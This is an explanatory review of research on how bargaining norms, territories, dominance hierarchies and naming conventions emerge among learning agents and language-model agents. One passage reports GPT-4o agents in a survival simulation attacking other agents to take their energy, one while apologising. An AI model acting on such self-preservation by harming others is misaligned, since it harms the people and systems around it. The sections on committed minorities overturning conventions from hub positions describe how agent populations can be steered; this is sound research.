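Agents can also adapt faster simply because of whom they meet. If a group makes up 20% of the population and pairing is random, its members have 80% of their meetings with the larger group, whose members have only 20% of theirs with the smaller one. The small group therefore has four times as much reason to adjust to the large group as the large group has to adjust to it.

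*Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) simulated this with two groups whose members could demand 40, 50 or 60 out of 100. Neither group was prejudiced or better at bargaining. In each group, demands that earned more than the group's average became more common, and demands that earned less became rarer. When the groups were equally large, nearly 60% of runs ended in an equal split between them, and each group came out ahead in about half of the rest. When one group was only 1% of the population, the large group got 60 in about 62% of runs and the small group got 60 in fewer than 7%.

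Biologists call it the Red King effect when the slower-evolving of two species gains an advantage, and Bruner calls his result a cultural version of it. Against a random mix of demands, asking for 40 yields an average of 40, asking for 50 yields 33 and asking for 60 yields 20. The small group quickly learns to ask for 40, and the large group then slowly learns that it can ask for 60.

But if the safe demand is low enough, fast learning helps. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, varied the unequal demands in the model of Axtell and colleagues, starting agents with empty memories and random first demands. The table sets the average payoff against partners who are equally likely to make each demand beside the group she found to gain as the size difference grew:

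| Low and high demands | Low pays | 50 pays | High pays | Group that gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 | 45 | 33 | 18 | Large |
| 40 and 60 | 40 | 33 | 20 | Large |
| 30 and 70 | 30 | 33 | 23 | Large |
| 20 and 80 | 20 | 33 | 27 | Small |
| 10 and 90 | 10 | 33 | 30 | Small |

Once the low demand falls below 25, the high demand yields a higher payoff than the low one, and the advantage switches to the other group. The small group's advantage is weak because the equal split is the most common outcome in those games.

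The original 30/70 game is near the boundary, and the effect there depends heavily on how agents first treat strangers. In O'Connor's simulations with 18 agents in one group and two in the other, the large group came to demand 70 in about 20% of runs, rising to about 85% as she increased the chance that agents open with 70 against a group they have never met. In the 20/80 game, similar suspicion, risk aversion or an existing norm that the majority should get more each turned the small group's advantage into a disadvantage. Poorer people tend to be more risk-averse, so this process is more likely to disadvantage a small group that is already poor than a rich one.

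Several other changes weaken or reverse the effect. Bruner found that it disappears if the same fraction of each group switches to its best reply in every round, since both groups then adapt equally fast. The effect also requires agents to recognise each other's group reliably. With a minority of 25%, an error rate above 5% in reading the marks made the equal split overwhelmingly likely. If agents interact more with their own group, the unequal norm is no less likely, but the minority suffers from it less often. In a different game, where two agents want to meet but prefer different places, a minority of 5% got its preferred place in over 64% of runs. Its members adapted quickly here too, but their best reply was often to insist on their favourite.

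What a group has at stake can matter as much as its size. In the simulations of *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025), senior researchers who were expected to contribute more to a joint paper had more to lose if the collaboration failed, so they adapted faster. The norms that emerged could therefore favour junior authors.

### From the models to artificial agents

Bruner presents his effect as a possible cause of minority disadvantage but does not claim that it explains most real cases. The agents in all these models cannot talk, refuse a partner or join forces, and their winnings do not make them stronger in the next bargain. They also remember groups rather than individuals, which may be a reasonable simplification in large populations. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024), an artificial decision-maker learned to predict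 what each trader would sell. It learned the traders' group marks before it could learn their individual skills, and the traders, who were also learning, changed their behaviour to fit its predictions. This happened much more in larger populations.

Language models can track individuals better, at least in small groups. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them share out points for ten rounds. When agents could keep points for themselves, the group name alone had little effect, typically about 2 points out of 10 in favour of their own group. Watching each group favour itself increased this favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 OpenAI models, and it extended to strangers with the same label. This supports the idea that a meaningless label comes to matter through history. When a scripted history showed their own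 group favouring the other one, all 15 models favoured the other group too. But if a member of their own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 models favoured the outsider. GPT-6 Astra and two recent Claude models divided points almost evenly after ordinary play, although Astra did take sides after a scripted history of polarised groups.

Chen's agents handed out points and could not make conflicting demands, so the experiment does not show whether language models would settle into a 70/30 norm. They also seemed to conform to what they had seen, whereas Axtell and colleagues' agents yield because yielding gets them more. A conforming agent might keep accepting 30 even after its partners became willing to give it half.

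## Learning agents that fence off a shared resource

In the models so far, the modellers chose the agents' options, such as fight or yield, or demand 30, 50 or 70. An agent that learns by trial and error has to discover for itself that it can hold a territory. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put 12 such agents in a simple video game with a field of apples. The field was a common-pool resource, which means that it was hard to keep others out and that whatever one agent took left less for the rest. Fisheries and grazing land are the usual examples. The agents were neural networks, tiny by current standards, and could not talk, but researchers still use descendants of the game, as in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026).

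### The commons game

Apples grow back faster near other apples. After an agent picks one, the chance that it regrows at each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| None | 0% | No regrowth in this episode |

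Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the field resets but the agents keep what they have learned. An agent that spares the last apple in a patch keeps the patch alive for everyone, but any of the other 11 agents can take that apple a moment later. An agent alone on a small map did not have this problem and learned to harvest without using up its apples.

Each agent learned independently through Q-learning, and only its own apples counted as reward. It estimated how much future reward each action would bring, given what it currently saw. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, sometimes acted at random, and corrected its estimates as rewards arrived.

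Agents could also fire a beam that removed anyone it hit from the game for 25 steps. Agents earned no points for firing and lost none when hit, but the target lost picking time and the shooter lost time chasing and aiming.

Perolat and colleagues followed the group with four measures:

- **Efficiency:** the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- **Equality:** 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' totals.
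- **Sustainability:** the average time at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking through the episode gives about 500, and stripping the field early gives much less.
- **Peace:** the average number of agents in play at any moment, which is 12 if nobody fires.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Apples were plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random, and efficiency was already close to its peak. They learned to head for dense patches and not to use the beam, since removing a rival brings no benefit when apples are plentiful.

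The field then collapsed because the agents had become so fast at picking apples that the apples had no time to regrow. At the worst point, the field was bare about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

Recovery began at around episode 1,500. Some agents discovered that when apples were scarce, removing a rival left more for them. They gradually learned to fire even when apples were less scarce. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their original levels. An agent in time-out picks nothing, so the shooting reduced the pickers to a number the field could support. In a comparison run without the beam, the agents often exhausted the field before the episode ended. The recovery therefore came from conflict, and no agent had to learn restraint for the sake of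 the others.

To test whether the agents could have done better with less shooting, Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that fired with agents that did not and compared their earnings in every proportion. Late in training, those that fired earned more in every mix, so the only Nash equilibrium was for everyone to fire. The group earned most when seven agents held their fire, but most of the benefit of this restraint went to the agents that still fired. Once more than five agents held their fire, each additional one that did so raised the earnings of the remaining shooters and lowered those of the other agents that did not fire.

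### One armed agent, and rooms with one door

In a second experiment, only one of the 12 agents could use the beam. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and kept a healthy stock of apples there. The 11 unarmed agents generally stripped the rest of the map, and the armed agent collected more than they did.

The armed agent harvested sustainably because it would be the one to collect whatever it left to grow, not because it had more foresight than the others. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games that includes a walled version of the apple field, makes the same point. It explains that defending a room turns one hard problem for a group into several easy problems for single agents, and that agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily if they first learn to keep others out. But the armed agent's lead over the others overstates the benefit of its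 fence, because part of that lead came from the ruin of the land outside.

Perolat and colleagues then gave every agent the beam again and added walls. Three maps had apples in the same places and differed only in whether each region had one entrance, three entrances or no walls. Earnings were more unequal where a region had a single entrance. There, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time, although all the agents had the same abilities. On the map with evenly spread apples, the others eventually caught up. On a fourth map, where one region had denser apples that regrew faster, they never did. An early lead did not last on the maps with three entrances or no walls.

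In the hawk-dove model, a more valuable resource attracts more challengers. On the fourth map, however, the early leader kept its advantage only in the best region. A doorway probably helps the occupant, which can see intruders coming and has only one direction to cover.

### Property or force

Perolat and colleagues describe the armed agent's territory as "privatized" and note that lobster fishers and participants in laboratory games also divide shared resources into territories. But a property right requires others to recognise an owner. The unarmed agents kept away because they could lose 25 steps of picking if they went near the armed agent, and nothing suggests they would have respected its patch if it had no beam.

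Under the owner-keeps convention, agents yield even when they might well win. The unarmed agents could not win, so their turning back is weak evidence of the convention. A better test would be to take the beam away from the occupant, or give one to a newcomer, and see whether intruders still turned back. Perolat and colleagues did neither, but their main experiment gives little reason to expect that intruders would. When all 12 agents had beams on an open field, they fired at one another more and more freely.

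Anagnou and Salge's behavioural tests do not help much here. One test is whether a regularity depends on the agents' power to punish. The territory passes, but a protection racket would pass too. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses Heyes's proposal that there are three kinds of normative behaviour: compliance, enforcement and commentary (explicit approval or disapproval). Conformity alone seems too weak a requirement, since female fruit flies copy one another's taste in mates and so create local traditions. The apple pickers showed compliance and a self-serving kind of enforcement, but had no means of commentary.

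A game's rules can also make a claim secure. In a task from *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two players race to claim a resource, and the game registers the claim. The first sole claimant gets 1 point and the other player loses 1. Later claims change nothing, so the winner's claim holds whether or not the loser accepts it.

### Learning to enforce a rule

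An owner's claim is backed by more than the owner's own threats when agents with no stake in the resource punish trespassers. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied how agents learn this kind of punishment, using a food taboo instead of land. Agents earned 4 points per berry, but one of the 24 berry colours was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent earned only 1 point for each further berry. Because the harm was delayed, populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

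In other populations, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared in a different colour to the others. An agent that hit a marked agent with a punishing beam gained 15 points, and the marked agent lost 35. If the target was unmarked, the punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35. The agents first learned not to hit unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones. They began to avoid the berry only after this enforcement had become reliable.

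Köster and colleagues then added a "silly rule", a second taboo on a harmless berry. It gave the agents more practice at punishing and at learning what brings punishment. They ended up eating fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many kinds were taboo. Some populations with one taboo relapsed into punishing indiscriminately, but none with two did. The extra rule raised the group's total score only in the middle stages of training, perhaps because each correct punishment lost the group 20 points, even when it enforced a useless rule.

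So pointless norms may be useful while agents are learning. The experiment does not explain where norms come from, because the researchers supplied the taboos. They also rewarded agents for each correct punishment, so the experiment does not show why a self-interested agent would punish others when doing so lowers its own reward.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents developed the rule themselves. Each agent saw a public record of who had punished whom and learned to predict what the group would disapprove of. It got a bonus for punishing in line with its prediction and a penalty twice as large for punishing against it. In one game, berries grew fastest when agents planted a single colour, but half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Groups trained this way were more likely to converge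 on one colour, and they earned more even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. Some converged on blue, which was nobody's favourite, because of chance patterns in their early planting and punishing.

The total number of zaps in that game hardly changed, but the agents used them differently. A count of hits, or a measure like peace, therefore cannot distinguish enforcement from fighting. These agents also had a built-in motivation to punish as the group does, so they were not purely self-interested. No agent in either study had land for others to defend.

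### Paying to be left alone

Agents can extract a share of a resource without weapons. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents gather fruit on one side of a map and greens on the other. At night they stay near a campfire because they lose points in the dark. Eating both foods together earns ten times as much as eating one. Agents can pick food up and put it down, but they cannot fight or take what another agent is carrying. Food on the ground goes to whoever reaches it first.

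After about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents began to trade. Two agents stood a square apart, each put down half a unit of food, and then they swapped places. The gap gave each agent time to take its food back if the other cheated. When the researchers took control of one agent and tried to cheat its partner, the partner always saved its food. But when they acted as outsiders, they intercepted food in seven of the eight pairs they tested.

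In four of the five main trials, the agents divided into two trading pairs. In the fifth, an agent called Pink had only greens, while Blue and Orange both had fruit. Pink learned to leave some greens on the ground for Orange. Orange went to collect them, and Pink and Blue traded undisturbed. When the researchers took control of Pink and left no greens, Orange got in the way of the trade by moving onto the square where Blue had put down fruit for Pink, and the researchers took back Pink's offer.

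Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, an idea from anthropology in which those who have plenty of food let others take some because guarding it would take more effort than the food is worth. It also resembles paying protection money, since Orange got greens without giving any fruit, purely because it could spoil a trade. Nobody outside a pair defended that pair's food, so giving Orange greens was the easiest way for Pink to protect the exchange. The same behaviour appeared in three of ten later trials in which fruit and greens were not equally abundant.

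### Rank instead of possession

When two agents want the same thing, they can also use identity to settle who yields. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) had groups of six learning agents play a hawk-dove game in random pairs. A hawk that met a dove got 5 and the dove got −2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. Neither agent arrived first, and each could see only which opponent it faced.

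In each pair, one agent came to play hawk and the other dove. The researchers trained 300 groups of six agents, which developed 248 different hierarchies. Only 17 of these contained a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways, and 300 random draws would yield about 245 different rankings, so an agent's rank seems to depend on luck. When the researchers blurred the agents' view of whom they were facing, the hierarchies weakened.

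The payoffs show who gains. In a strict ranking, an agent's average payoff per meeting depends on how many of the other five it dominates:

| Agents dominated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2 |

If the agents could not tell one another apart, in equilibrium each would play hawk 5 times in 13 and receive an average payoff of about −0.77. Compared with that, the hierarchy leaves five agents better off and the one at the bottom worse off. The bottom agent still can't gain by playing hawk against a superior, because the superior also plays hawk and the bottom agent would get −10 instead of −2.

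This arrangement also avoids the problem of who bears the burden of enforcement, because a dominant agent punishes a subordinate that challenges it just by continuing to play hawk. That is its best choice anyway as long as its subordinates usually yield. A clash hurts the dominant agent too, but clashes are rare once all the agents have learned the dominance order.

Rachum and colleagues then placed trained agents among untrained newcomers. With two trained agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relations with one another matched the old hierarchy in 80% of cases (the median across trials), compared with 50% expected by chance. Presumably a newcomer that both trained agents dominate learns to yield in general, and one that dominates both learns to insist. The hierarchy could thus outlast the agents that formed it. But in preliminary runs where agents learned faster, they sometimes held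 a rank for a while and then moved to another.

### Agents that already know about property

None of these learning agents started with a concept of ownership, but language models have absorbed one from human text, along with ideas about rank, fairness and theft. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models form status hierarchies too, but only under specific conditions. The prompt can also supply part of the result. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), language-model agents could rob one another, and the prompt stated that a victim who gave in became the robber's subordinate.

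Language models can also comment on one another's behaviour. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed them in a grid world with scarce food and limited lifespans, where they could leave texts that outlasted them. An AI observer found cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at governance. Such a text could mark a claim while its author was away, which a beam cannot do.

Agents that already share a cue for ownership do not need thousands of episodes to learn one. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models agree on such cues. They wrote 42 short stories about disputed things and asked 24 model configurations and 108 people recruited in China to divide 100 points of ownership among the claimants. On average, two people placed about 70% of their points the same way, as did a person and a model, while two models placed 83% the same way.

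That agreement should make it easier for models to coordinate. But they also split ownership more evenly within each answer than people do, and two agents can't use a nearly even split to decide which of them should yield. In one story, someone digs a piece of amber out of wet sand, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up. Another person later finds the amber and is the first to take hold of it. The typical human answer gave everything to that second person. The models fell into two groups, one giving that person 40 points and the other 70.

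The models also judged long-term occupation differently from people. In another story, one person inherits a remote cottage. A second person, believing it is abandoned, moves in and repairs it for years, and the neighbours come to see this person as the owner. People typically gave the heir 89 points, while the models gave 45. Models gave the later holder 16 more points in stories where others recognised that holder as the owner than in stories where they did not, while people gave about 4 fewer. The stories differed in other ways too, so recognition may not be the only cause. If agents acted on such judgments, an agent could strengthen its claim to a resource by getting others to call it the owner.

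People split into distinct camps over 14 of the stories, but the models converged on a single view in 11 of these. When one person forged a sword from another's iron, one camp of people gave the maker 14 points and a larger camp gave 70, as did the models. A population of such agents might treat a question that divides people as already decided, in this case in favour of makers over suppliers.

Xiao and colleagues asked models only for their opinions, and a model that knows who owns something may still take it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed pairs of agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83% of trials when the prompt didn't mention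 a game. These are old models, and since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, there may have been only six trials of each kind. One attacker seemed aware that it was doing something wrong. It told the other agent, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive," before announcing its attack.

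## Language models that agree on a name, and minorities that change it

Language models often agree about who owns a thing before they have dealt with one another, presumably because they learned from similar text. Forming a new convention together is a different ability. To test it, researchers need equally good options, so that agents cannot choose by working out which is fairer or more correct. In the naming game, each agent tries to pick the same word as its partner, and any word will do.

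### The naming game

Luc Steels developed the naming game to test whether a language can organise itself without fixed rules, according to *Detection of communities with Naming Game-based methods*. In a simpler 2006 version by Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues, one agent says a word to another. If the listener already knows the word, both forget all their other words. If not, the listener adds the word to its list. The game ends when all agents have the same single word left.

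Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave a version of this game to language models. The journal *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. Each step goes as follows:

1. The simulation picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a word, usually a single letter, from the same list. Neither sees the other's choice, and the list appears in a new random order each time.
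3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its last five pairings, including both choices and the points.

The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points in a 100-round game between two players. They did not tell the agent that it belonged to a group or that its partner kept changing. No agent could see how many others used a word, and none earned points for agreement across the group.

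An agent that chooses a word its partner will pick with probability p earns 100p − 50(1 − p) points on average. That average is −35 when the partner is equally likely to pick any of the ten words on a list, and 100 when everyone uses the same word. An agent therefore does best by choosing the word its next partner is most likely to pick. This is the same coordination game as the tie-break by task number, but with more options, so a convention again holds without punishment.

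Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model, either Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which is current. At first, several letters were about equally popular and most pairs failed to match. Then one letter pulled ahead, and everyone was using it within about 15 rounds, except in the Llama 2 groups, which took longer. Llama 3 agents also reached full agreement in groups of 200 and with lists of 26 letters.

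### A group can have a preference that its members lack

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should have won equally often if the letters were interchangeable. The favourites differed between models. The agents' initial preferences explain part of this. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A on their first move, and their groups always settled on A.

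But groups also developed favourites when single agents had none. Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and asked thousands of agents with empty memories to choose. They then ran 40 groups of each model:

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
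| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

Chance could explain how far each percentage in the middle column is from one half. The group results for the three Llama models clearly differ from one half by more than chance would explain. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and traced how it arises in Llama 3.1. After a match, an agent almost always repeats its word. After a mismatch on its first move, it almost always switches to its partner's word. Neither habit favours M or Q, and on their second move agents still choose M about half the time (48.7%). The bias appears when an agent's memories conflict. If an agent plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M, it next chooses M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chooses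 Q only 45% of the time. Across the most likely histories, agents choose M 56% of the time on their third move. Agents then meet M more often, so they match on M more often and have more reason to repeat it.

A test of a single agent with an empty memory cannot detect this, because the preference appears only after certain histories. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, is not the only cause. The raw version of Llama 3.1 had no initial preference between two random strings, but chose one of them 63% of the time on its second move.

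### How a few agents can overturn a convention

A committed minority is a set of agents that always promote one convention and never adapt. The critical mass is the smallest share of them that overturns an established convention. A simple model shows why there should be a threshold. Ordinary agents all start with the old word, and each then uses whichever word most of its last five partners used.

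Ordinary agents switch to a new word when at least three of their last five partners used it. If 10% of a large group is committed to the new word, only about 1% of ordinary agents will have met that many committed agents. They switch but soon meet users of the old word and switch back, so the new word's share settles at around 11%. If 20% is committed, about 6% of ordinary agents switch, which raises the share to 25%. Now 10% of ordinary agents have mostly met the new word, so its share rises to 28%, then 31%, and so on until everyone uses it. The critical mass for these agents is about 16.5%.

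Language models do not follow this rule exactly, and Flint Ashery and colleagues measured very different thresholds. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter and then added agents committed to the other:

| Model | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 (42%) |
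| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The often-quoted range of 2% to 67% for the critical mass therefore reflects differences in both the model and the direction of change. A minority that pushes towards the group's favourite letter needs fewer members. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started in full agreement on Q drifted to M with no committed agents. The 67% figure corresponds to 16 of 24 agents, which is a majority. An experiment with people found a critical mass of 25%, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%.

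These figures are rough. In a group of 24, one agent is 4% of the total. The Llama 3 groups were larger and had shorter memories than the others, and each of their results rests on only three runs. For the other three models, a minority counted as successful only if it overturned the convention within 30 rounds, so some that failed might have succeeded with more time. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated simple agents that follow the majority around them, with committed agents moving among them. In many of their settings, even a small committed minority eventually converted everyone.

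### Had the models read about the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) dispute that these conventions arose spontaneously. The models' training data probably included research on coordination games and their outcomes. The models may just be reproducing that material, which would look the same to an observer as forming a convention spontaneously.

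To check, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said to repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that play would converge on one option. Barrie and Törnberg argue that disguising the words would not help, because the payoffs reveal the structure. Convincing evidence would need a game that no model has read about, or control over what the models read in training.

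They also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's list to the last word it matched on, which partly builds in later agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defend this rule as a standard part of the naming game in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Better evidence comes from later simulations in which agents had no list to narrow, only a memory of their last five pairings, and most groups still reached agreement.

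On the charge that the models knew the game, the reply makes four main points:

- **The models think they have one partner.** When the researchers asked several models whether they faced one player or a whole population, every answer was one player. If agents then stuck to their first successful word, as the models recommend, different pairs would settle on different words and the group would never agree.
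- **Knowing the game does not tell an agent which word will win.** It cannot explain why groups favour M when single agents do not.
- **Minorities overturn conventions.** An agent that followed a script of keeping the winning word would ignore them.
- **Some groups abandon a convention unprompted.** Nothing in the theory of coordination games would lead Llama 3.1 to leave Q when everyone is using it.

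The third point is weaker than it looks, because a model repeating the theory from its training data would also change its word after meeting several partners who used a different one. The spontaneous switch in Llama 3.1 is much harder to explain as recall. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination from training data is a serious problem for this kind of research.

The objection matters more if language models are standing in for people, because agents trained on the theory are poor subjects. Barrie and Törnberg note that human subjects pose a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. The objection matters less if the aim is to learn how groups of AI agents behave, because deployed agents will have been trained on the same papers and will still need to settle on one of several equally good options.

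### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers that used groups of language models to study social behaviour. The auditors checked six conditions, whose initials give the name:

- **Profile:** agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they respond to one another, and do not just read a summary of what others did.
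- **Memory:** they remember earlier events.
- **Minimal control:** the instructions do not dictate the result.
- **Unawareness:** agents cannot tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the outcome with data on people.

Only 14 simulations met all six conditions, and 91% clearly failed at least one.

To test unawareness, the auditors showed each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the study was about. The models were right in 65% of cases. Studies of public goods and shared resources were especially easy to recognise, with at least half the models identifying the purpose of about nine in ten. Earlier models scored 51% in a pilot review of 39 papers, and the auditors take the increase as a sign that the problem grows with capability. But the two reviews covered different sets of papers,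 which may explain part of the increase.

The six models also rated 51% of the instructions as steering agents towards the expected result. Their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers on a sample, and the models tended to flag harmless descriptions of an agent's personality.

The auditors then reran five experiments with the suspected flaws removed:

| Experiment | What the auditors changed | Result |
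|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies among three agents | Agents had to infer relationships from conversation | Stable patterns of alliance fell from 61% to 34% |
| Passing on a message | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Following the crowd | Agents heard opinions in discussion, not as a list | Fewer agents changed their answers |
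| Making friends in a growing network | Agents met for conversation and did not see how many friends others had | A few agents still attracted many more friends than the rest |

The fake-news result is the clearest, because bias in agents that were told to be biased is not a discovery. The experiment with friends and enemies is harder to interpret. Hiding the relationships made the theory less obvious, but it also removed facts that the agents needed to form stable alliances, so the drop may have two causes. Every rerun for which the audit names a model used an older one, such as GPT-3.5.

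The naming-game study was among the 39 papers in the pilot review, but not among the five reruns. The audit's principles are meant for studies that draw conclusions about people, not for research on machine groups as such, and Flint Ashery and colleagues had said that they were not using models as stand-ins for humans. Any study of emergence is still worth checking for steering. In the naming game, the researchers rewarded agents for matching, which makes some agreement likely, but they gave no hint of which word to choose.

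### Who meets whom

In the experiments with 24 agents, any agent could meet any other. Most real agents deal with a limited set of partners, and some have many more than others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects conventions in groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

Calling a language model for every move would have been too expensive at that scale, so the simulation used policies that an earlier study had extracted from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Each policy is a table that gives, for every possible memory, the probability of choosing each of two words. With two words and a memory of five pairings, there are 1,365 possible memories, including shorter ones from the start of the game. On each move, the simulation looks up the agent's memory in the table and draws a word according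 to the probabilities listed there. The earlier study had checked that these tables closely reproduce the models' behaviour.

The agents chose between 11 pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "young" and "old", which come from a test for stereotypes. Passaro and colleagues placed them on four types of network. With 10,000 agents, these looked as follows:

| Network | Partners per agent |
|---|---|
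| Fully connected | All 9,999 others |
| Unequal | At least 4 and at most 100, with an average of 8.6 |
| Nearly equal | At least 4, with an average of 4.8 |
| Equal | Exactly 4 |

Agents running three of the four models agreed fastest when they could all meet and slowest when each had four partners. The largest slowdown was 12-fold, when QwQ agents chose between "she" and "he". Llama showed no consistent pattern.

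The network usually did not affect which word won. The two exceptions, both with GPT-4o, were "she" against "he" and "tall" against "short". When all agents could meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. When each agent had four partners, "he" won in 71% of groups of 1,000 and in every group of 100,000.

The network sometimes affected whether a convention formed at all. Llama groups of 1,000 or more never agreed on "young" or "old" when everyone could meet, but they always did on the equal and nearly equal networks. Agreement depended on agents keeping the same partners throughout, and it failed again when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled all the links before every pairing. Stable partners can presumably settle on a word locally, and it can then spread.

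### Influence from position

Passaro and colleagues then looked for the critical mass in groups of 10,000. They started with everyone agreed on one word and placed committed agents in the best-connected positions (the hubs), at random, or in the least-connected positions at the edges. They counted a convention as overturned at a given number of committed agents if at least half of 200 runs flipped. The medians across all models, word pairs and directions of change are:

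| Position of committed agents | Unequal network | Nearly equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 260 (2.6%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Random | 1,600 (16.0%) | 1,280 (12.8%) |
| Edges | 3,490 (34.9%) | 1,540 (15.4%) |

On the unequal network, an attacker who controls the hubs needs about one sixth as many agents as one who places them at random, and less than one thirteenth as many as one confined to the edges. No condition reversed this order. Results varied widely around these medians. The average for hubs was 9%, or 900 agents, because some conventions were very hard to overturn. In seven cases, all with committed agents at the edges, the convention changed only when the entire group was committed. Some Llama conventions collapsed with no committed agents.

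A short calculation suggests why hubs matter so much. In the main simulations every link is equally likely to be used, so an agent with twice as many links takes part in twice as many pairings. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they fill 2.5% × 55/8.6, or about 16%, of the places in all pairings. The 1,600 randomly placed agents also fill about 16%. The 3,490 agents at the edges have about four links each, which again comes to roughly 16%. By this estimate, the three minorities take part in the same share of meetings, and a hub has no more effect per meeting than anyone else. (The match with the 16.5% in the simple model above is probably a coincidence, since the medians for individual models vary widely.)

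The reshuffling test supports this reading. Hubs normally reach a high rate of successful matches slightly earlier than other agents. They kept almost exactly the same lead when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's partners without changing how many links each agent had.

The shape of the network also affects how secure a convention is against randomly placed agents. The table gives the median number needed in a group of 10,000. For each word pair, the favoured word is the one that usually wins when everyone can meet:

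| Model | Word to overturn | Everyone can meet | Four partners each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Favoured | 1,660 | 1,220 |
| GPT-4o | Other | 1,020 | 510 |
| Phi-4 | Favoured | 2,880 | 1,280 |
| Phi-4 | Other | 2,620 | 1,020 |
| QwQ-32B | Favoured | 4,350 | 4,220 |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 2,300 | 700 |
| Llama 3.1 | Favoured | 2,370 | 3,070 |
| Llama 3.1 | Other | 20 | 30 |

A test in which any agent can meet any other would therefore overstate the security of most GPT-4o and Phi-4 conventions, but understate it for Llama's favoured words. It would also miss the effect of hubs, which real networks of agents may well have. Passaro and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as having highly hierarchical interactions.

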